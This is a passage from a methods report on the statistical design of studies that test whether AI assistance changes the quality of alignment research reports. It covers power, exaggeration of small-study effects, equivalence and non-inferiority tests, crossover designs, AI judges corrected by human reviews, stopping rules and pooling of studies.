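A significant difference found in a small study may be real without being large, although a team may assume that only a large difference could be detected in so small a study.

Suppose AI assistance improves reports by 0.3 standard deviations, the top of the range that Naqvi and colleagues consider typical for comparisons between active ways of teaching. The 72-review study has a standard error of 0.289, so a difference is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.289 = 0.57. The study would find a significant difference about 18% of the time. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 0.57 / 0.3 = 1.9 times the true effect, and 2.4 times on average.

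Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this average overestimate the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign, which here would mean that AI assistance appears to make reports worse when it really improves them. For the 72-review study:

| True effect | Power | Average overestimate if significant | Wrong sign if significant |
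|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 6.8 times | 17% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 2.4 times | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1.5 times | almost never |
| 0.8 | 79% | 1.1 times | almost never |

A large sample can still be far too small for the effect being studied. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, a statistically significant difference. But earlier research on the sex ratio at birth had mostly found differences of around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from a study of that size would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

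An apparent effect can also disappear as more data come in. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, one way of prompting the model appeared to improve its score by 0.054 with 12 items (p = 0.021), but with all 25 items the difference was −0.005. This was not one of the study's main planned comparisons, and when a study makes several comparisons, one can easily look significant for a while. A team that stops collecting reviews as soon as a difference becomes significant would report the 0.054 improvement as its result.

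To calculate the likely exaggeration, a team needs a plausible guess at the true effect. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing it on outside evidence, because a small study's own significant estimate is probably too large. They also warn against planning around the smallest effect that would be important, since the true effect may be smaller. No earlier study has reliably measured how much AI assistance improves alignment reports, so it's sensible to try several values, as in the table.

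Toffalini and Altoè (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these calculations help neither to design studies properly nor to interpret results. They say that if nobody believes an effect is exactly zero, researchers should test whether it exceeds the smallest size that matters. They still see a use for the calculations in teaching and in discussing studies that didn't follow good research practices. Lakens (2025), a co-author of the critique, reports with some surprise that Gelman sees the calculations as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice.

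The critics are right that a minimum-size test answers a better question, but it would not fix the 72-review study's low power, because showing that an effect is larger than 0.2 takes more data than showing that it is larger than zero. The exaggeration arises because people pay attention to an estimate only if it is significant. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the study's estimates are correct. A team can avoid adding to the problem by committing to publish its estimate and confidence interval whatever the result, though readers may still remember only the significant studies.

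### What a null result means

If AI assistance made reports worse by 0.3 standard deviations, the 72-review study would still find no significant difference about 82% of the time. A developer might then wrongly conclude that handing work to AI agents doesn't lower its quality.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) finds the same problem in studies that ask people which of two AI models gave the better answer. Lee's rule of thumb for 90% power is to collect about 2.63 divided by the square of the preference margin, which is how far the winning model's share of votes exceeds one half. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, the margin is 0.06 and the study needs about 730 judgements. For ratings, an effect size of 0.3 means that a random rating of AI-assisted work is higher than a random rating of unassisted work about 58% of the time, and the rule then gives roughly 370 judgements.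 Both figures are a best case because they assume that all the judgements are independent.

Lee recommends that researchers who can't get the required number describe the comparison as underpowered instead of inconclusive. This wording helps readers understand that a failure to find a difference reflects the size of the study.

Showing that two conditions are about equally good requires a different test. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) recommends equivalence testing with two one-sided tests. The team first decides how large a difference would matter, say 0.3 standard deviations. It then runs one test to rule out a benefit larger than 0.3 and another to rule out a harm larger than 0.3. If it can rule out both, it can call the conditions practically equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and +0.3.

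The 72-review study could not pass that test. Its 90% interval extends about 0.47 in each direction, so even if the two conditions had the same average score, the team could not rule out a benefit or a harm of 0.4. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the conditions truly are equal, the team would have to treat any difference up to 0.84 as unimportant. On a ten-point scale, that is about a point and a half, which can separate a report that reviewers would reject from one they would accept.

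A moderately larger study would not be enough either. Detecting a true effect of 0.3 with 80% power would require about 158 reports per condition, each reviewed by three of the same nine reviewers. The field would have to produce 316 reports, and the reviewers would have to complete 948 reviews, or about 105 each. At half an hour per short proposal, each reviewer would spend more than 50 hours reviewing.

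## Designs that get more information from few reviewers

One experiment will not get 316 reports from a subfield of 60 people or 948 reviews from nine reviewers. Some designs get more information from the same effort, mainly by making differences between authors, questions and reviewers affect both conditions equally, so that the differences cancel. The benchmark is the 72-review study, which could detect a difference of 0.81 standard deviations.

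### Having each author work both ways

In the 72-review study, 24 authors wrote one report each, so the best authors could end up in the same condition by chance. In a crossover design, 12 authors each write two reports on different questions, one with AI and one without, so a talented author raises the average of both conditions.

If half of V_output comes from differences between authors, the output term falls from 0.050 to 2 × 0.15 / 12 = 0.025, and the minimum detectable difference falls to 0.68. With one report per author, the team would need about 36 authors and 108 reviews to detect the same difference.

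The team can also cancel differences between questions by having one author answer question A with AI and question B without, while another does the reverse. If questions account for a further third of V_output, only 0.05 is left.

| Design (24 reports, 72 reviews) | Authors | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One report each | 24 | 0.81 |
| Two reports each, one per condition | 12 | 0.68 |
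| The same, with authors swapping questions | 12 | 0.57 |

Using fewer authors also leaves more people to review. In the earlier example, 12 authors left six reviewers from the pool of 36, and 24 authors would leave three.

The gains are smaller if AI helps some authors much more than others, because 12 authors are also a small sample of those differences. A variance of 0.1 in how much AI helps would raise the figure from 0.68 to 0.72.

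Authors may also improve with practice, because by the second report they know the template. This doesn't bias the comparison if half of them start with AI and half without. Carry-over, where working in the first condition changes how someone works in the second, is a worse problem. For example, an author who has watched a model structure an argument might use the same structure a week later when writing without AI.

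Suppose AI improves reports by 0.3 standard deviations, and authors who start with AI keep half of that improvement when they later work alone. Half of the unassisted reports are then 0.15 better than they would have been without earlier AI use, so the unassisted average rises by 0.075 and the measured benefit falls to 0.225. A break between reports helps people forget content but not skills. Having everyone write the unassisted report first prevents this carry-over, but then the study can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of AI.

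With 12 authors, a test for carry-over would reliably detect only an effect of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, so finding none would be very weak evidence that none exists. The team therefore has to judge in advance whether carry-over is likely. A crossover suits authors who already use AI every day, because they probably have little to learn from one more session. Separate groups are safer if the study introduces a new tool or includes training.

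### Asking reviewers to choose between two outputs

A reviewer can read two reports on the same question, one AI-assisted and one unassisted, and say which is better, instead of scoring each report separately. The comparison cancels out the question's difficulty and the reviewer's leniency. If AI makes no difference, the AI-assisted report should win half the time.

For 80% power, a team needs about 85 independent pairs to detect a true preference of 65%, and 29 to detect one of 75%. If the variances are those assumed for the 72-review study and each pair compares work by different authors, these preferences correspond to effect sizes of about 0.5 and nearly 0.9.

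The 85 pairs would require 170 reports, which is still a lot. The 24 reports in the example make only 12 pairs, and the AI-assisted report would have to win at least ten of them for a significant result. The study would have 80% power only if AI-assisted reports truly won 87% of the time. Asking reviewers only which report is better wastes information, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. It's better to have them score both reports too, and to use the difference in scores for the main analysis.

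Several reviews of one pair don't count as several independent pairs. If three reviewers judge each of 29 pairs, the 87 judgements are worth only about 59 independent pairs under the same assumptions, whereas 87 independent pairs would be enough to detect a 65% preference. An analysis that treats all 87 judgements as independent also has a false positive rate of about 11%. The team should calculate the share of reviewers who preferred the AI-assisted report in each pair, then analyse the 29 shares.

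Alignment researchers also often disagree about which of two proposals is better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four researchers scored the three proposals written for each question. When one researcher scored one of these proposals above another, other researchers shared that preference only 53% of the time. The proposals may have been unusually alike, because a model had written and filtered all of them.

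Researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time, up from 59% for confident preferences before the discussion. But across all revised preferences, agreement was 49%. Discussion may therefore help mostly by showing people which of their opinions deserve confidence, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

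A study could collect independent scores first and then add a discussion round. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues classified, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Talking often can't resolve another 23%, in which the two researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise.

### Dividing a budget

A team with a fixed budget can buy more outputs or more reviews of each. Ignoring differences in reviewers' taste for AI-assisted work, the variance of the result is proportional to

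(V_output + V_noise / *k*) × (output cost + *k* × review cost)

where *k* is the number of reviews per output. More reviews shrink the first bracket, but they enlarge the second because the team can then afford fewer outputs. The product is smallest when *k* is

√((output cost / review cost) × (V_noise / V_output))

If a report costs $3,000 and a review $300, this is √(10 × 0.5 / 0.3), or about 4. The next table shows what a budget of $120,000 would buy at those prices:

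| Reviews per report | Reports | Total reviews | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 28 | 112 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 20 | 180 | 0.78 |

Using three reviews instead of four barely reduces sensitivity and takes 22 fewer reviews. When reviewers are hard to find, the team should use three.

The best number of reviews per proposal can be higher for short proposals because they vary less in quality, even though they cost little relative to reviews. Si and colleagues paid $300 per idea and $25 per review. At those prices, with V_output at 0.1 and V_noise at 0.7, the formula gives about nine reviews per human idea, while they collected two to four.

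The formula isn't useful for full papers, because it assumes that the team can keep buying reviews at $300 each, and the panel has only nine people. The Alignment Journal's organisers put the cost of a typical paper at $50,000 or more, and at that cost the optimum is about 17 reviews per paper. Even getting nine reviews of each of 24 papers would require every panel member to review all 24, which would take each of them nearly 100 hours at four hours a paper.

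### Using human reviews to correct AI ratings

AI models can rate as many outputs as a team likes, but Chen, Guo and Li (2026) warn in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that treating such predictions as real observations produces too many false positives. If an AI judge is biased toward AI prose, adding more of its ratings will make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting the bias.

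Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a way to use AI predictions without assuming that they are accurate. Human reviewers rate some outputs. The AI rates those outputs too, along with many further ones. The estimate for each condition is then

average AI score of the further outputs + average (human score − AI score) on the outputs that both rated

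Suppose the AI gives 200 further AI-assisted reports an average of 7.0. On the 12 AI-assisted reports that humans also rated, the AI's average is 6.8 and the humans' is 5.9. The AI's scores are 0.9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 6.1. This is above the humans' average because the AI's scores suggest that those 12 reports were slightly worse than usual.

The team has to make this correction separately for each condition, because the AI may be biased toward AI-assisted work. The 12 reports should also be a random sample from the larger set. If humans rate only the short ones, the correction may be wrong for the long ones.

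How much this helps depends on the correlation between AI and human scores. According to Chen, Guo and Li, the number of human-rated outputs needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the variance by at most 25%, which would lower the minimum detectable difference from 0.81 to 0.71. Halving the number of human-rated outputs would require a correlation of about 0.7.

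The 25% saving also requires an almost unlimited supply of further outputs. With only as many further reports as human-rated ones, the saving is 12.5%, and the minimum detectable difference is 0.76. If the team had those 24 extra reports, it could instead spread its 72 human reviews over all 48 and detect a difference of about 0.7 without any AI ratings. So AI ratings make sense mainly when outputs take almost no work to produce, which is never true of unassisted reports by alignment researchers.

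If the AI's scores are poor, the original method can do worse than human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version, which uses the human-rated outputs to decide how much weight to give the AI scores, and presented it as always improving on human ratings alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. A dozen human-rated outputs are too few to set the weight reliably.

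For normally distributed scores, Mani and colleagues find that the tuned version helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human-rated outputs. With 12 outputs in a condition, the threshold is 0.32. This version also tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. A safer variant splits the outputs in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other, but it needs a correlation above 0.5. With that variant, a judge that correlates 0.5 with the humans would not reduce the number of reviews needed in the 72-review study.

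A better judge may not solve the problem either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. Its setting differs from research review, but a study of the newest AI assistants will also have to use judges that are about as capable as the assistants.

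Having an AI judge score the same 24 reports that the humans rated, then comparing reports with equal AI scores to reduce noise, can remove the effect being measured. Suppose AI assistance improves reports by 0.5 standard deviations, and the judge's scores rise by 0.5 as well. If human scores rise by half a point for each point of AI score, the adjustment subtracts 0.25, which is half of the real benefit. If the judge also gives AI-assisted reports a bonus of 0.5 for their polished prose, its scores rise by 1.0 in total and the adjustment subtracts 0.5, the entire benefit.

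The analysis can safely adjust for an AI or human rating of a paper that each author wrote before the team assigned conditions, because the condition can't have influenced that rating. But the rating measures only the author's skill, so adjusting for even a perfectly accurate rating would do no better than the basic crossover's 0.68.

### How well AI models judge research

Everything above depends on the correlation, so it matters how good the judges are. For alignment, the most relevant evidence is *TASTE*. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one seemed clearly better. For each pair, one researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and score them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That researcher's preference was treated as the right answer.

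Baig and colleagues estimated how well experts do by comparing these answers with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The experts were right 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, only just better than chance on 92 pairs. The other models were right 41% to 59% of the time.

The 77% is the rate of agreement with one confident colleague on pairs chosen to be easy, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. It doesn't mean that experts can identify the better of two ordinary proposals 77% of the time. The models have also improved since the test, which did not include Fable 5.2, the model Desai and colleagues used to identify authors.

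The details are more worrying for a study that matches questions across conditions, because it has to compare proposals about the same question. When shown the question, Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs about different questions but only 31% of pairs about the same question. Models tended to pick whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on same-question pairs to 47%. These figures are rough because there were only 18 same-question pairs, but they give no reason to trust a model with such comparisons.

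If scores are roughly normal, 60% accuracy on randomly chosen pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 and a saving of about 10%. The saving would presumably be smaller on harder pairs.

Results from other fields are somewhat better. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, compared GPT-5 Pro with The Unjournal's paid evaluators on 45 economics and social science papers. The model's ranking of the papers correlated at 0.52 with the humans' average, or 0.44 after adjusting for the fact that an average is less noisy than one person's score. Two human evaluators' rankings correlated at 0.43 with each other. Klotzbücher and colleagues conclude that the model is comparable to an additional expert.

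That conclusion overstates how many reviews the model would save. The saving depends on the ordinary correlation between scores, not the correlation between rankings. GPT-5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the humans' average, compared with 0.57 between two individual humans. A correlation of 0.34 saves about 12% of reviews. With 45 papers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.58, so the saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third. The model also avoided extreme scores and scored papers 6.4 points higher than the humans did on a 100-point scale. Human reviews can correct for the higher scores but can't restore distinctions that the model failed to make.

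Training AI judges on expert ratings makes them better at predicting experts' preferences. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-written hypotheses that were based on the scientists' own recent papers. No AI judge that hadn't been trained on these ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with them. A fairly small model trained on the ratings picked the hypothesis that a scientist preferred 62 to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being judged. For comparison, peer reviewers at 46 conferences agreed with one another about pairs of papers 61% of the time.

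The human figure comes from different work and different raters, so it doesn't prove that the model beats peer reviewers. Still, 62 to 69% would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.37 to 0.56 and savings of 14 to 32%. The difficulty for alignment is getting enough training data. Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from more than ten times as many scientists as work in technical AI safety, while *TASTE* produced 1,071 overall scores.

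AI models seem to be better at finding specific problems than at giving scores. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms.

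A study could use this ability to find mistakes that the whole panel missed. Reviewers would see the AI's criticisms after scoring and could then revise their scores. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, organisers gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review without a score, for under $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, though they thought the AI gave minor issues too much weight. Only 14% of the reviewers and organisers who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so revisions may be rare.

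Several AI reviewers are not a substitute for several people. Kim and colleagues found that 21% of criticisms overlapped between pairs of AI reviewers, compared with 3% between pairs of humans. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that asking an AI judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated, and that scores can change when the judge does, even if the work stays the same. A team that uses AI ratings should therefore use the same version of one model throughout.

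### Stopping early

A team can save reviews by stopping once the answer is clear, but only if it plans the stopping rule in advance. If it tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, its false positive rate is about 8%. With five such tests, it is about 14%.

The usual solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early looks. With one look halfway through and one at the end, the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the first and 0.048 at the second. This keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, and the final test is only slightly stricter than usual.

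The stopping rule would seldom shorten a study this small. To stop after 12 reports and 36 reviews, the AI-assisted reports would have to lead or trail by about 1.1 standard deviations, or two points on a ten-point scale. If the true difference were 0.81 standard deviations, the study would stop early about a fifth of the time. Results from a study that stopped early would also exaggerate the effect, for the same reason that significant results from small studies do.

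Stopping rules are more useful when reviewers become available over many months, because the team can then plan several interim analyses and a larger maximum sample size. Each analysis should come after a complete, balanced batch. Someone outside the review panel should run it and tell the others only whether to continue.

### Showing that AI assistance does little harm

A developer deciding whether to hand over research to AI may only need to know that the work does not get much worse. A non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of equivalence testing, checks this. AI-assisted work passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality (assisted minus unassisted) lies above minus the margin, where the margin is the largest loss in quality the team would accept.

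If the two conditions are equal, the 72-review study needs a margin of 0.81 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing this test. That is a loss of 1.5 points out of ten, which few people would call acceptable. If AI improves reports by 0.3 standard deviations, a margin of about 0.5 is enough, but the team can't assume that it does. Swapping questions in a crossover would reduce the margin to 0.57 even if AI makes no difference.

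The team should choose the margin before seeing any data, based on the consequences of accepting a loss that large rather than on what the study has enough reviews to test. A small drop in average quality may be acceptable if it comes with three times as many exploratory reports. It probably isn't acceptable for a report that argues a model is safe to deploy, because one serious error could matter more than the average.

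Carelessness can also help a study pass a non-inferiority test. Reviewers who can't tell good work from bad will score both conditions alike, and with enough of their ratings the study will pass. Baig and colleagues came close to this situation when they had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues rightly attributed the result mostly to noise.

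They also entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting, where nobody else knew that AI had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. The test was realistic, but two proposals are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Reports with planted errors also guard against wrongly concluding that AI-assisted and unassisted research are equally good. If the reviewers don't mark those reports down, their failure to find a difference between the conditions is only weak evidence that there is none.

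### What goes wrong in practice

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI access changes human performance, mostly randomised trials in areas such as biology, software and medicine. The median study had 110 participants.

One common problem was that people in the control group used AI anyway, since chatbots, unlike most drugs in clinical trials, are available to anyone. Suppose 30% of the unassisted authors in an alignment study secretly use AI, and AI truly lowers quality by 0.5 standard deviations. The study will measure a loss of only 0.35, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to cheating. The amnesty may be the most useful of these in a field where authors use AI constantly.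 The team should report results both with and without those who confess, since dropping them could leave an unusual group of authors.

Authors also know whether they have AI, even if reviewers don't. Those who expect AI to help may try harder when they have it, and in a crossover they may save their effort for the assisted report. Blinding the reviewers can't prevent this. The practitioners disagreed less about the problem than about how to interpret it, since people's expectations are also part of how they use AI in ordinary work.

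Models can also change during a study. One practitioner found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the old version. If every participant gets the new version at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result reflects a mixture of two systems. If the assisted authors finish at different times, they may have used different versions. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee access to fixed versions for the length of a study. Without that guarantee, a team should have the authors in both conditions write during the same few weeks and schedule the reviewing, which is slower, for later.

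METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published lessons from a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people to work for eight weeks with either AI or only the internet. It took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during that time. AI did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the three core tasks, which surprised most experts.

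On this account, the main obstacle to running more such trials is finding people who can organise them, and cost comes second. The 72-review study would cost far less, about $94,000 plus staff costs, assuming $3,000 per report and $300 per review. But someone would still have to chase nine busy reviewers, check files for names, and keep track of who has seen which reports.

The biology trial was easier to run in other ways, because its organisers could recruit novices and knew what counted as success. METR expects both recruiting participants and defining success to be harder in trials with experts. It also notes that adding another AI model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants, but in alignment each new model would need its own set of reports, which the same few people would have to review.

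### Pooling small studies

A single team is unlikely to reach large enough numbers, but several teams can combine their results. If five teams each ran the 72-review study with separate panels, and AI had the same effect in each, the combined minimum detectable difference would be 0.81 / √5, or 0.36. If the true effect varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because they used different models, the minimum detectable difference would be 0.44.

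In a small field, however, the five panels may consist of the same nine people:

| Minimum detectable difference, five studies | Separate panels | Same nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers mostly agree about AI-assisted work | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Reviewers split (V_reviewer-by-condition 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.62 |

If the nine reviewers are split, four more studies with the same panel mostly measure the same nine opinions more precisely. The teams would do better to divide the available reviewers among themselves, or to run their studies in different subfields.

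Five crossover studies with swapped questions and separate panels could together detect a difference of about 0.26 if reviewers mostly agree about AI-assisted work. They would need 120 reports and 360 reviews, while a single conventional study would need 316 reports and 948 reviews to detect a difference of 0.3. The five studies would still need 45 reviewers, more than most alignment subfields could supply, but a field of several hundred people might recruit that many over a few years.

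Pooling works only if the studies measure the same thing. The teams need to use the same questions, rating scale, descriptions of what each score means, and definition of "AI-assisted". If one panel is harsher than another, the harshness cancels when assisted and unassisted reports are compared within each panel. A panel that uses only scores from 4 to 7 is a bigger problem, since a one-point difference means more there than on a panel that uses the full scale. The teams can detect this by having every panel rate the same three or four reports, kept private between studies.

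Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that shared libraries of tasks would save much duplicated work. For alignment, such a library could contain research questions that experts have already judged to be about equally difficult. It would have to stay private, or authors could prepare answers and models might learn the questions in training.

The studies also have to be published whatever they find, or the pooled result will exaggerate the effect, as selected single studies do. Preregistration, or recording the plan publicly before the data arrive, makes missing studies easier to notice. The plan should name the main outcome, the number of reports, the stopping rule, any non-inferiority margin, and the exact version and instructions of any AI judge. Choosing one main outcome is especially valuable in a small study. If the 72-review study tested five outcomes and corrected for multiple comparisons,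 its minimum detectable difference would rise from 0.81 to 0.99.

METR also found it very useful to have recorded experts' predictions before the biology trial. An alignment team could ask researchers outside the panel to predict the difference between conditions, so that nobody can later claim to have expected the result.

A public plan can weaken the blinding, though, because reviewers read the forums where people would share it. If the plan lists the research questions and which authors will use AI for each, a reviewer can look up which papers were AI-assisted. The team should deposit the full plan with a registry that records the date and keeps the plan sealed until the last review is in.
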